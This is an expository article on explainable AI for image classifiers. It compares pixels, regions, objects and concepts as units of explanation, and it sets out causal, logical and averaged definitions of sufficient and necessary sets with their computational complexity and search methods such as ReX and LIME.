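# Choosing the units of explanation for image classifiers: pixels, regions, objects or concepts

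## What it means to explain a classification by parts of the image

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "beagle", "pizza" or "traffic light". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions of constants set by training on labelled pictures. No programmer wrote a rule for telling a beagle from a pizza, so finding out why a network chose a class for a particular picture takes investigation after the fact. A common kind of explanation identifies parts of the picture that were enough for the decision, or without which the decision would have changed. Before giving such an explanation, the investigator has to decide whether a part is a single pixel, a patch, a whole object, or something more abstract such as "striped".

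### From picture to score

Researchers in this field often use the network ResNet-50 as a test case. According to OpenVINO's documentation page *resnet-50-pytorch*, its input is one colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. Its output is 1,000 scores, one for each class in the competition version of ImageNet, a large collection of hand-labelled photographs. The highest-scoring class is correct for about 76% of test images.

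The raw scores can take any value. A last step, softmax, turns them into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The classifier picks the class with the largest number, and that number is its confidence in the class. The example code in the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used software library, does this and prints the winning class with a percentage. ESIEE's *Pretrained Models*, a university tutorial, warns against reading such a percentage as the chance of being right, since a network can give a high score to a wrong class.

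The winning class can also have a low score. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ran Google's Inception network on a photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar. The network gave "electric guitar" a score of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. Each of the three classes has its own explanation. The fretboard explained the incorrect top prediction, "electric guitar", because it looks much the same on both kinds of guitar.

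Ribeiro and colleagues found the fretboard with a method they called LIME. It cuts the photograph into patches, greys out random sets of them, records the classifier's confidence each time, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Each patch's weight is its score. An attribution map is a list of such scores, one for each pixel or region, showing how much it mattered to the output. People usually see it as a heatmap laid over the photograph, with warmer colours where the scores are higher.

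An attribution map ranks the parts of an image but doesn't show how many of the top-ranked parts are enough to produce the classifier's decision. To test this, researchers use a mask, which is a list of zeros and ones with one entry per part. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) sets out a version in which a 1 leaves a pixel unchanged and a 0 replaces it with a value chosen in advance. The classifier then runs on the edited image to check whether the decision stays the same.

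### Two questions about one dog

Suppose a photograph shows a husky in a red collar on a lawn, with a wooden fence behind it, and a classifier labels the photograph "dog".

A set of image parts is sufficient if the classifier's output stays the same when the rest of the image is covered. For example, if a classifier labels a photograph of a husky "dog" and still does so when only the head is visible, the head is sufficient. The next step is to test half the head, or the muzzle alone.

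A set of parts is necessary if covering all of them together changes the classifier's decision. To test whether a dog's head is necessary, we can cover it and leave everything else visible. The classifier may well still output "dog" based on the legs, tail and body. In that case, the head is not necessary, even though it was enough on its own. Changing the decision might require covering the whole animal.

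The smallest region that is enough for a classification differs from the smallest region whose removal destroys it whenever a picture holds the same evidence more than once. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, a paper from 2021, illustrates this with a photograph of several dogs. Any one dog may be enough for the right class, but covering that one leaves the others in view. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, showed the same difference in a photograph of seals. The smallest region that was enough contained bits of one seal's face, including whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise it, but the classifier's confidence in "seal" stayed above 0.9. The smallest region whose removal destroyed the decision was much larger because it had to include the evidence of every seal.

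The parts of a photograph that explain its classification also depend on which class is being explained. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) also uses a husky as its example: general dog features explain the label "dog", whereas a distinctive fur pattern or blue eyes explain why the same animal is labelled a husky rather than another kind of dog.

### Pixels, regions, objects and concepts

To cover "half the head" of the husky in the photograph, a computer needs a list of the pieces it may cover. The smallest piece that an explanation may keep or remove is its unit. For this photograph, the units could be pixels, regions, objects or concepts.

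A pixel is a single dot of the image, such as a dark one on a husky's nose. Current work still defines explanations in terms of pixels. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), for example, defines a sufficient explanation as a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the classification. Pixels need no preparation because the image is already divided into them.

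A region is a patch of neighbouring pixels, such as the white fur on the husky's muzzle. It may be a square from a grid, but more often it is a superpixel, a connected patch of pixels that an algorithm groups by colour and position without identifying objects. If the fence behind the husky is also pale, one superpixel can contain both fur and fence.

Objects are things in the scene, such as the whole husky, the collar or the fence. A person or a second model has to outline them, which brings in assumptions about what the scene contains.

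A concept is a human idea such as "furry" or "pointed ears", not a place in the photograph. A network computes many intermediate numbers between the pixels and the final scores, called its internal representation, and researchers look there for a pattern that corresponds to "furry". Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, remove a concept by editing those numbers, which leaves the photograph itself unchanged.

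### Counting the masks

Each unit is either kept or removed, so an image with n units has 2^n possible masks. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so using pixels as units gives 2^50,176 masks, a number with 15,105 digits. Dividing the same image into a four-by-four grid gives 16 regions and 2^16 = 65,536 masks. At a thousand images a second, a computer could try all of these in a little over a minute.

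Regions do not always reduce the number of masks that far. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) reports that LIME usually uses 50 superpixels. That gives 2^50 masks, or about 1.1 quadrillion, and testing them all at the same speed would take about 36,000 years, so LIME draws 1,000 of them at random. If the units in the husky photograph are the dog, the collar, the fence and the lawn, there are only 16 masks, and a person could look through all the edited pictures.

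Using regions instead of pixels leaves fewer masks to search, but it can make the explanation larger. Every set of regions is also a set of pixels, so with the same replacement value, the smallest sufficient set of regions can never cover less of the image than the smallest sufficient set of pixels, and it usually covers more. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) criticize an earlier tool that used square patches for this reason. It found minimal combinations of patches, but these could still contain pixels that the classifier did not need. Their own tool, ReX, can go down to individual pixels, but only by giving up exhaustive search, so the sets it finds are approximately minimal.

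### What the choice of unit changes

Some units of explanation cannot express certain causes. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the example of a classifier that labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone. The tone covers the whole image, so an explanation based on which superpixels are present or absent cannot capture it, but one based on concepts could. The choice of regions can also affect whether a fault is visible. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) explained a classifier of scanned documents that had learned to use identification codes printed on the pages. When they ran LIME with units drawn around the text, the shortcut showed up, whereas ordinary superpixels often obscured it for the same classifier. They conclude that changing how the image is divided changes the explanation problem itself, including what it means to cover a unit.

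Removal means something different for each kind of part. Removing a pixel changes one dot. Removing a region might leave a husky with a grey patch for a face, which looks unlike an ordinary photograph. Removing the whole husky means guessing what stood behind it and filling in more lawn and fence. Each of these edits puts something else in place of what it removes. Dabkowski and Gal pointed out that a plain green filling could pass for grass and so raise the score of classes that often appear with grass, such as "giraffe".

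A reader may also learn very little from the smallest set of pixels. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) took 100 pictures from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten classes, and kept only the 5% of pixels that mattered most to the networks, about 50 per picture. Four people shown these pixels named the correct class 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and roughly 94% for people who see the whole image. The networks did about as well on these pixels as on full pictures. On ImageNet, an average of 9% of the pixels was enough for a confidence of 0.9, and for one picture of a pizza those pixels lay mostly on the rim of the plate and the table. Kelly and colleagues found pixel sets whose average size ranged from 5% to 25% of the image across 15 networks. They mostly avoid calling these sets "explanations"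 because it is not obvious how well such small sets would explain anything to a human.

One response is to use larger units. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) offers superpixels as an alternative because its default method can return highly fragmented areas. Canizales and colleagues go further and use concepts, because pixels "often lack conceptual meaning". Shukla (2025) raises a similar concern about pixel arrays in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*. He wants to know whether a network recognises a cow by its body or by the grassland behind it, and a scatter of important pixels does not settle that until somebody decides which pixels show grassland.

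Carter and colleagues reply, reasonably, that if a network relies on patterns that look like nonsense, a faithful explanation should look like nonsense too. A method biased toward tidy, familiar shapes may lead people to believe that the network works as they hoped. The main disagreement over units is about this tension between faithfulness and readability. Pixels require few assumptions about what the network has learned, but they are hard to read. Larger units are easier to read because they bring in assumptions, from a person or another program, about how the image divides up, and the network may not use those divisions.

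Some evidence suggests that readable units help people catch a bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained one on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so that it learned to detect snow. They showed 27 people ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with the important superpixels. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. But the experiment had no comparison group that saw important pixels instead. Snow is also an easy case for superpixels because it is large, connected and all one colour, so the result may not hold for cues that are small or spread out.

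### How the units grew

The field started with pixels and added larger units later. After neural networks took over image classification in 2012, one of the earliest approaches mapped how strongly the class score would respond to a small change in each pixel. LIME made superpixels popular in 2016. *A Modified Perturbed Sampling Method for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanation* (2020), which presents a later variant of LIME, favors superpixels because pixels are hard to interpret and require a lot of computation. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) covers the steps that followed. TCAV, from 2018, measured how sensitive a network's output is to a concept that the user defines through example pictures. ACE, from 2019, found candidate concepts automatically among patches of images. Explain Any Concept later took its units from Segment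 Anything, a model that outlines the things in a photograph.

Work on concepts and work on smallest sets developed separately for some years, and researchers have only recently begun to combine them. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) looks for minimal sets of superpixels that keep at least 90% of the original confidence when the rest of the image is blurred, and uses them as a step towards explanations in terms of object parts. Canizales and colleagues search for minimal sets of concepts directly.

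## Stating the tests of sufficiency and necessity

Researchers who formalize the tests of sufficiency and necessity disagree about what can replace the missing parts of an image, and about whether "the decision" means the winning class or its score. Causal definitions use one fixed replacement value and the winning class. Logical definitions also use the winning class but allow any replacement values. Averaged definitions use the average score over many replacements.

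### A classifier with three regions

Suppose an image has three regions, A, B and C, and a classifier outputs "dog" if A and B are both visible, or if C is. A and B might be the head and body of one dog, and C a second dog. Each region can be visible or hidden, so there are eight possible masks. The classifier outputs "dog" when the visible regions are {C}, {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} or {A, B, C}, and some other class when they are {A}, {B} or none.

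Write U for the set of all units, and L(S) for the winning class when only the units in S are visible and the rest hold the replacement value. U∖S stands for every unit outside S. Then:

- S is sufficient if L(S) = L(U).
- S is necessary if L(U∖S) ≠ L(U).
- S is complete if it is both sufficient and necessary.

A set that passes one of these tests is minimal if no smaller set inside it passes the same test.

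{C} is a minimal sufficient set, and so is {A, B}, since neither A nor B is sufficient alone. {A, B} is minimal even though it has twice as many regions as {C}, because removing either region would make it insufficient. To undo the decision, we have to hide C and either A or B, so the minimal necessary sets are {A, C} and {B, C}. Both are also sufficient because they contain C, which makes them the minimal complete sets too. The minimal necessary and minimal complete sets can differ. If the classifier needed A and B together and C played no part, {A} and {B} would each be necessary, but the minimal complete set would be {A, B}.

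### Causal definitions

The causal definitions come from the theory of actual causality, which the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed to determine when one particular event caused another. In this theory, a set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if changing those facts would have changed the outcome, and changing only some of them would not. When testing this, we can hold other facts as they actually were. For example, suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would still have broken. But if we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hit it, the bottle would not have broken without her throw, so the theory can count her throw as a cause.

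Chockler and Halpern apply the theory to classifiers in *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024). They define explanations relative to a set of contexts, which can be different images or partly covered versions of one image. A set of pixels, with their original values, explains the label "cat" if three conditions hold. First, giving those pixels their original values produces the output "cat" in every context. Second, in every context where the pixels already have those values and the label is "cat", at least one of them is part of an actual cause of the label. Third, no smaller set meets the first two conditions.

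The condition about actual causes requires an explanation to contain only part of an actual cause. Suppose three people vote for a candidate who needs only one vote. Ann's vote alone explains the result, because it would have been enough whatever the others did, and because it is part of an actual cause, namely all three votes together. Under an earlier definition by Mothilal and colleagues (2021), an explanation had to contain a whole actual cause, so only the three votes together would qualify. Chockler and Halpern find this unreasonable. By the same rule, a cat's ears and nose could not explain "cat" if its tail and hind paws would also have been enough. The three votes together meet a different test, that of a complete set, because they are enough for the result and cancelling all of them is the only way to change it.

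When the conditions fail in some contexts, Chockler and Halpern accept a partial explanation and attach two probabilities to it, one for sufficiency and one for the condition about causes. Both probabilities depend heavily on the choice of contexts. Most people have no brain tumour, so a single ordinary pixel in a brain scan can explain the output "no tumour" with both probabilities high. To avoid this, they take the contexts from patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and require probabilities very close to 1.

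*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) uses only one context, the blank image in which every pixel holds the replacement value. An explanation is a minimal set of pixels that brings back the original class when restored, which is the minimal sufficient set defined above. The paper proves that such a set corresponds to an actual cause, in that its absence causes the blank image *not* to get the original label. In the three-region example, the blank image is not labelled "dog" because C is hidden, and restoring C would bring the label back. The proof assumes that the blank image gets a different class from the original. If it gets the same class, the empty set is already sufficient and explains nothing.

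Kelly and Chockler also test for necessity by starting from the full image and hiding pixels. A minimal necessary set is a cause in the everyday sense, because without {A, C} the classifier would not have labelled the image "dog". They reason that necessary sets always exist because the whole image is one. This too holds only if the classifier gives the blank image a different class.

These tests treat pixels as independent, so hiding one does not change the others. Chockler and Halpern adopt the assumption for simplicity but consider it generally false, because a cat's ear makes a cat's eye nearby likely. Chockler and colleagues defend it as accurate, since an object placed in front of a cat does not alter the rest of the photograph. That defence is good enough for the definitions, because a program can set any pixel without changing its neighbours, so every test has a clear result. The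 dependence between pixels still matters, because many of the edited images look like nothing in the training data.

### Logical definitions

Formal logic offers tests without a fixed replacement value. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, define two kinds of set:

- An abductive explanation is a minimal set S such that *every* possible input that agrees with the original on S gets the original class.
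- A contrastive explanation is a minimal set S such that *some* possible input that agrees with the original everywhere outside S gets a different class.

In symbols, with x for the original input, x′ for any possible input and κ for the classifier:

- abductive: ∀x′: (x′ = x on S) → κ(x′) = κ(x)
- contrastive: ∃x′: (x′ = x outside S) ∧ κ(x′) ≠ κ(x)

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that keeps the class the same however the rest of the image is replaced, a much stricter requirement than in the causal version. If the candidate is a husky's head, the output has to stay "dog" even when the rest of the picture is filled with cats. A contrastive explanation is a necessary set whose contents can be replaced in at least one way that changes the class. This requirement is much weaker, so a few pixels can be enough.

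In *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) relax the tests by considering only inputs within a chosen distance of the original. Their example is a classifier of three numbers that outputs 1 if the first number is between 0 and 2 and four times that number is at least the sum of the other two. For the input (1, 1, 1), changing any one number far enough changes the output, so the abductive explanation must include all three. If the changes can total at most 1, fixing the first number is enough to keep the output at 1.

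The distance limit also links explanations to adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that the classifier assigns to a different class. The features that an adversarial example changes always contain a contrastive explanation. Huang and Marques-Silva can therefore compute abductive explanations with any suitable tool that searches for adversarial examples, querying it at most once per feature.

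### Why sufficient and necessary sets overlap

In the three-region example, every necessary set shares a region with every sufficient set. For instance, the necessary set {A, C} shares A with the sufficient set {A, B} and C with the sufficient set {C}. If a necessary set and a sufficient set had no region in common, hiding the necessary set would leave the sufficient set visible. The output would then have to be "dog" because the sufficient set is visible, and something other than "dog" because the necessary set is hidden, which is impossible.

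Ignatiev and colleagues prove a stronger result for abductive and contrastive explanations, building on Raymond Reiter's work on fault diagnosis in the 1980s. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. They prove that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. In the three-region example, the contrastive explanations are {A, C} and {B, C}. C alone hits both, and without C, both A and B are needed. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {C} and {A, B}, which are also the minimal sufficient sets.

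The duality can reveal explanations missing from a list, including one missing from the paper that proved it. Ignatiev and colleagues use a small decision tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a text. It predicts "reads" for short texts, except those that continue an old thread and have an unknown author. For a short text by a known author in a new thread, they give {short, new thread} as the only abductive explanation. But the two minimal ways to change this prediction are to make the text long and to change both its thread and its author. The minimal hitting sets of {length} and {thread, author} are {length, thread} and {length, author}. So {short, known author} is also an abductive explanation, which is correct because the tree predicts "reads" for any short text by a known author.

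Kelly and Chockler connect the logical and causal definitions by showing that a minimal set that preserves the class in all possible contexts is an abductive explanation. They also equate contrastive explanations with causal sufficient sets, but this is correct only from an unusual starting point, the blank image. The smallest changes that would turn the blank image into a "dog" are {A, B} and {C}. If one starts from the full three-region image and hiding is the only change allowed, the contrastive explanations are {A, C} and {B, C}, which are its necessary sets.

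### The ladybug that becomes a newt

The argument for overlap assumed that a sufficient set stays sufficient when more of the image is restored. This always holds for a monotonic classifier, meaning one where L(T) = L(U) whenever L(S) = L(U) and T contains S. Abductive explanations do not need this assumption, because fixing more features only leaves fewer inputs that could change the class. With a fixed replacement value, the assumption can fail.

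In an example from Kelly and Chockler, ResNet50 correctly classified a photograph of a ladybug with a confidence of 0.46. They found a small set of pixels that was sufficient for "ladybug", but when they restored a few more pixels from the photograph (10 according to the caption, 20 according to the main text), the output became "adolescent newt".

In a simplified version, let P be the sufficient pixels, Q the few added ones and R the rest of the photograph. Suppose the classifier outputs "ladybug" whenever P is visible, except when Q is visible and R is hidden. R is necessary, because hiding it leaves P and Q visible and changes the output to "newt". The sufficient set P and the necessary set R have no pixels in common, so the duality fails.

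Adding units to a necessary set can also make it no longer necessary. Hiding R changes the output from "ladybug", but hiding both Q and R leaves only P, and the output is "ladybug" again. Trimming a set one unit at a time also becomes unreliable. Starting with the whole image and trying to drop R, then P, then Q removes only Q and leaves {P, R}, although {P} is enough.

Kelly and Chockler restore the overlap by using a stronger kind of sufficiency. A set is multi-context sufficient if it preserves the class in every context of a chosen collection, such as all partial maskings of the image. {P} fails this test because of Q, but {P, R} passes it and overlaps with both minimal necessary sets, {P} and {R}. With all partial maskings as contexts, the same argument by contradiction works for any classifier, monotonic or not.

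One of their lemmas about this stronger kind of sufficiency has its inclusion reversed. They state that every minimal multi-context set lies inside some minimal single-context set, provided the blank image is among the contexts, but {P, R} does not lie inside {P}. Instead, every multi-context set contains a minimal single-context set, because a set that works in every context also works on the blank image, and can be trimmed there until it is minimal. The overlap result still holds because its proof doesn't use this lemma.

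### Averaged scores and two meanings of "necessary"

Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2025), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, work with scores instead of winning classes. They fill the hidden units with content drawn at random from a reference distribution and average the resulting scores for the class in question. Let f(S) be this average when the units in S keep their original content. Then, for a tolerance ε:

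- S is ε-sufficient if |f(U) − f(S)| ≤ ε.
- S is ε-necessary if |f(U∖S) − f(∅)| ≤ ε.

Here f(U) is the score of the untouched image, and f(∅) is the baseline, the average score when all of the original is hidden. A set is necessary in this sense if hiding it lowers the score about as much as hiding everything.

A region can be necessary under the causal definitions but not under the averaged one. Suppose the whole image scores 0.90 for "dog". Hiding one region lowers "dog" to 0.40 and gives "wolf" 0.45, while hiding everything lowers "dog" to a baseline of 0.02. The region is necessary in the causal sense because hiding it changes the winning class. But for any tolerance below 0.38, it is not necessary in the averaged sense, because the rest of the image holds enough evidence for "dog" to keep the score 0.38 above the baseline.

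A region can also be necessary in the averaged sense but not in the causal sense. Bharti and colleagues tested a network that detects bleeding in brain scans, using the average training image as the replacement. When they masked all the bleeding in one scan, the score fell to about 0.64, the same as for the average image, so the masked regions were necessary in the averaged sense. With a cut-off of 0.5, however, the output would still have been "bleeding". The causal test identifies what changes the decision, which may be very little of the image when the score is near the cut-off, while the averaged test identifies everything that raises the score above its baseline. Calling a region "necessary" therefore means little unless the author says which test it passed.

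The reference distribution matters as much as the formula. For photographs of celebrities, Bharti and colleagues used a generative model that fills hidden areas to match their surroundings. The sufficient set for "smiling" was the smile itself. Hiding the smile did not remove the evidence, because the model consistently painted a new one to match the rest of the face. The necessary set also had to include features such as the dimples and eyes, and even with these hidden, only half of the generated faces lacked a smile. Covering the mouth with a grey patch might have given a quite different answer.

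A similar overlap result holds in the averaged theory. Bharti and colleagues put the condition on the set instead of assuming a monotonic classifier. S is ε-super-sufficient if every set that contains it is also ε-sufficient, and they define ε-super-necessary sets in the same way. An ε-sufficient set and an ε-necessary set must overlap if at least one of them has the "super" property and ε is less than half the distance between f(U) and f(∅). In the dog-and-wolf example, that limit is (0.90 − 0.02)/2 = 0.44. With a larger tolerance, a score of 0.46 would count as close to both 0.90 and 0.02, and the contradiction that forces the sets to overlap would disappear. If both sets have the "super" property, their union is both ε-sufficient and ε-necessary.

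To look for sets that do well on both tests, they choose a maximum size and minimise a weighted sum:

α · |f(U) − f(S)| + (1 − α) · |f(U∖S) − f(∅)|

The parameter α ranges from 0, where only necessity counts, to 1, where only sufficiency counts. If the sum for the best set is ε, that set is ε/α-sufficient and ε/(1 − α)-necessary. This follows because neither term can be negative, so each is at most ε, and dividing by its weight gives the bound.

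These bounds can be loose. Suppose the region in the dog-and-wolf example scores 0.85 on its own, giving gaps of 0.05 for sufficiency and 0.38 for necessity. With α = 0.5, the sum is 0.215 and both bounds are 0.43. With α = 0.9, the sum is 0.083, and the bounds are 0.09 for sufficiency and 0.83 for necessity. The necessity bound is then nearly useless, because a gap of 0.83 would mean that "dog" still scored 0.85 with the region hidden.

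Bharti and colleagues also relate the weighted sum to the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. They treat the region and the rest of the image as two players. The region's Shapley value is the average of what it adds to a blank image (0.83) and what it adds to the rest of the image (0.50), or 0.665. They state a theorem that, for every α, this value is at least |f(U) − f(∅)| minus the weighted sum. However, they prove it only for α = 0.5, where the lower bound is 0.88 − 0.215 = 0.665. For α = 0.9 the lower bound would be 0.797, which is above the actual value.

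### Adding a confidence threshold

The basic causal tests require only that the original class gets the highest score, and among 1,000 classes the highest score can be tiny. Kelly and Chockler show a photograph that ResNet50 labels "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6, but the sufficient set they extracted from it gets the same label with a confidence of only 0.04. They therefore introduce δ-confident sets, which are sufficient sets that keep the class with a confidence of at least δ · c, where c is the original confidence. With δ = 0.5, the threshold for the washbasin is 0.3, so this set fails.

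For a necessary set, the threshold applies to whichever class scores highest after the set is hidden. In the dog-and-wolf example, "wolf" scores 0.45, half of 0.90, so the region is δ-confident for any δ up to 0.5. The threshold ensures that the new class has a high enough score, but not that the evidence for "dog" is gone, so this definition still differs from the averaged one. Kelly and Chockler's algorithm for complete sets omits this check and tests confidence only for the pixels it keeps.

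They call a complete set 1-complete if the classifier is also as confident in it as in the original image, in practice to four decimal places. Matching the original can require adding pixels that lower the confidence. A complete set for the washbasin scored 0.757, so they added "adjustment pixels" to bring it down to 0.6.

### How hard the sets are to find

Checking that a set of units is sufficient takes one run of the classifier if the units outside the set are replaced with a fixed value. Checking that the set is minimal can take far more runs. If the classifier is monotonic, it is enough to leave out each unit in turn, so a set of 2,000 pixels needs 2,000 further runs. Otherwise, one may have to try every smaller subset, of which there are almost 2^2,000.

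Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given set is a minimal sufficient set is co-NP-complete. When the answer is no, a single counterexample can quickly confirm it. But no method can always find the answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of pixels, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

Kelly and Chockler extend the result to necessary, complete and multi-context sets. Their proof for multi-context sets works if a computer can list the contexts. If the contexts are all the partial maskings of n units, there are 2^n of them, and confirming even one counterexample may be infeasible.

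Finding the *smallest* sufficient set is a separate problem. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) analyses it for networks built from ReLUs, a standard component that turns negative numbers into zero. The problem is NP-complete when the replacement value is fixed, NP^PP-hard when the class must stay the same with a given probability under random replacements, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the class must stay the same under every change within a given distance. Researchers widely believe that the last two versions are much harder than NP-complete problems. One run of the network tests a candidate set when the replacement value is fixed, while the other versions involve a count or a search over replacements for every candidate.

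Finding a set that is nearly the smallest is also hard in the worst case. Bassan and colleagues prove that, with a fixed replacement value, it is NP-hard to guarantee a set within a factor of n^0.9 of the smallest size, which is a factor of about 17,000 for n = 50,176 pixels. They add that such theorems do not directly limit how fast approximate methods run in practice.

Simpler models are easier to explain, but not always by much. According to *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), the smallest logical sufficient set is quick to find for a perceptron, which is a single weighted sum with a cut-off, because one can rank the inputs by importance and take the most important first. For a decision tree, the same problem is NP-complete. Contrastive explanations are easier to compute, and *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) gives a polynomial-time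 method for listing all of them for a tree's decision. The duality lets one derive sufficient sets from that list, but finding the smallest one means finding the smallest hitting set, which is itself NP-complete.

An image may also have many minimal sufficient sets. Chockler et al. (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, prove that there can be as many as there are ways to choose half of the image's units. A classifier that outputs "dog" whenever at least half of the units are visible reaches this limit. That makes 12,870 sets for 16 regions and about 126 trillion for 50 superpixels, so any one set would be a correct but very incomplete explanation.

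These results all describe how the amount of computation grows with the number of units. If the units are the four objects in the husky photograph and the replacement value is fixed, running the classifier on all 16 masks finds every sufficient, necessary and complete set exactly, whether or not the classifier is monotonic. Using larger units reduces the computation much less for the logical definitions, because even a single region can hold an enormous number of different patterns.

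## Finding and scoring sufficient and necessary sets of pixels

No computer can try all 2^50,176 masks of a standard 224 × 224 image, so programs that look for sets of pixels give approximate answers. Some rank the pixels by importance and add them to a blank image until the classifier predicts the original class again. Others start with a rough mask and adjust it a little at a time. Neither approach guarantees a minimal set.

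### Ranking pixels and adding them in order

Chockler and colleagues' tool, ReX, ranks pixels by responsibility. A pixel's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains it, or 0 if no such set contains it. In the three-region example, where the minimal sufficient sets are {C} and {A, B}, C has a responsibility of 1, and A and B have 1/2 each. The paper's definition and worked example both use the size of the set, but its pseudocode counts hidden regions instead, which would give all three regions 1/2.

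Exact responsibilities are out of reach for pixels, so ReX starts with large rectangles and works down:

1. It cuts the image at random into four rectangles.
2. It runs the classifier on the 15 combinations in which at least one rectangle is visible. (The whole image is one of these, so 14 runs are enough.)
3. It works out each rectangle's responsibility from the combinations that keep the original class.
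4. It takes the smallest successful combination, cuts its rectangles into four again, and repeats the test. If the class needs two rectangles together, ReX keeps one visible while it divides the other, then swaps them.
5. It stops when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels, or when all four have the same responsibility.
6. It shares each rectangle's responsibility equally among its pixels.

A single random cut can fail to show which pixels matter. If the dog's head is in the middle of the picture and each rectangle contains a quarter of it, all four are equally important. ReX therefore repeats the procedure from 20 different random cuts and averages the results. Chockler and colleagues show the effect of repetition on a photograph that ResNet50 labels "bus", although a person blocks the middle of the vehicle. One pass gave a crude map. Later passes produced a peak on each side of the person,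 and after 100 passes the highest was around the rear tyre, which alone was enough for the label "bus".

To extract a sufficient set, ReX starts from a blank image and restores pixels in order of responsibility until the classifier returns the original class again. This method is greedy, so it never reconsiders an earlier choice. If the ranking in the three-region example were A, C, B, ReX would return {A, C}, although {C} alone is sufficient.

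The number of classifier runs grows at most in proportion to the number of pixels, and the process took about 6 seconds per image. This speed depends on assuming that the most responsible pixels lie inside the most responsible rectangles. Chockler and colleagues accept that this assumption could fail, especially for adversarial images, but say they have not seen it fail in practice. Their claim is hard to confirm because nobody can compute the exact responsibilities for comparison.

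The greedy step works with any ranking. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) rank pixels using random masks. A pixel's score is the classifier's average confidence over the masks that leave the pixel visible. They draw each mask on a coarse grid, enlarge it smoothly and shift it at random, because switching pixels on and off independently can make the confidence jump erratically. Another popular method, Grad-CAM, computes a coarse map from one of the network's last layers. It is almost instantaneous but needs access to the network's internals, whereas ReX, RISE and LIME need only its outputs.

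Kelly and Chockler extend the greedy step to complete sets by editing two images at once. They copy the top-ranked pixels into a blank image and hide the same pixels in the original. The search ends when the classifier assigns the original class to the first image with enough confidence and a different class to the second.

### Optimising a soft mask

A mask of zeros and ones cannot change gradually. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, allow values in between, so that a pixel with a mask value of 0.7 is a blend of 70% original and 30% replacement. A small change in the mask then causes a small change in the classifier's confidence. A computer can calculate which changes help and make them repeatedly, a procedure known as gradient descent. To find a small region whose removal lowers the confidence, they minimise:

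f(m) + λ₁ · Σ(1 − mᵤ) + λ₂ · Σ|∇mᵤ|^β

- f(m) is the confidence in the original class after the edit. Minimising it pushes the mask to remove evidence for the class.
- Σ(1 − mᵤ) adds up how much the mask removes at each position u. This term keeps the removed region small.
- Σ|∇mᵤ|^β adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, each raised to a power β. It is large for scattered dots and small for one smooth patch, so it penalises raggedness.

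The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. Fong and Vedaldi used λ₁ = 0.0001, so if we ignore raggedness, removing one more position reduces the objective only if it lowers the confidence by more than 0.0001. To look for a sufficient set, they reverse the first two terms and minimise −f(m) + λ₁ · Σmᵤ, which rewards high confidence and penalises what the mask keeps.

The raggedness penalty makes the mask tidier and helps stop the optimiser from finding patterns that confuse the network instead of removing the object. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples with too little smoothing, the mask had swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it had sharp marks in the sky and left the pole it was supposed to remove. To prevent this, they learned a coarse 28 by 28 mask and enlarged it, shifted the image by a few pixels at random during the search, and used blur as the replacement.

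The resulting masks often covered only part of the object, such as the face of a Pekinese dog or the upper half of a truck. Fong and Vedaldi describe these parts as minimally sufficient, but they found them with the removal objective, which tests for something closer to necessity. One advantage of their method is that anyone can test its output by editing the picture. When they hid a box around the truck's back bumper, which a competing method had highlighted, the classifier's confidence in "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850.

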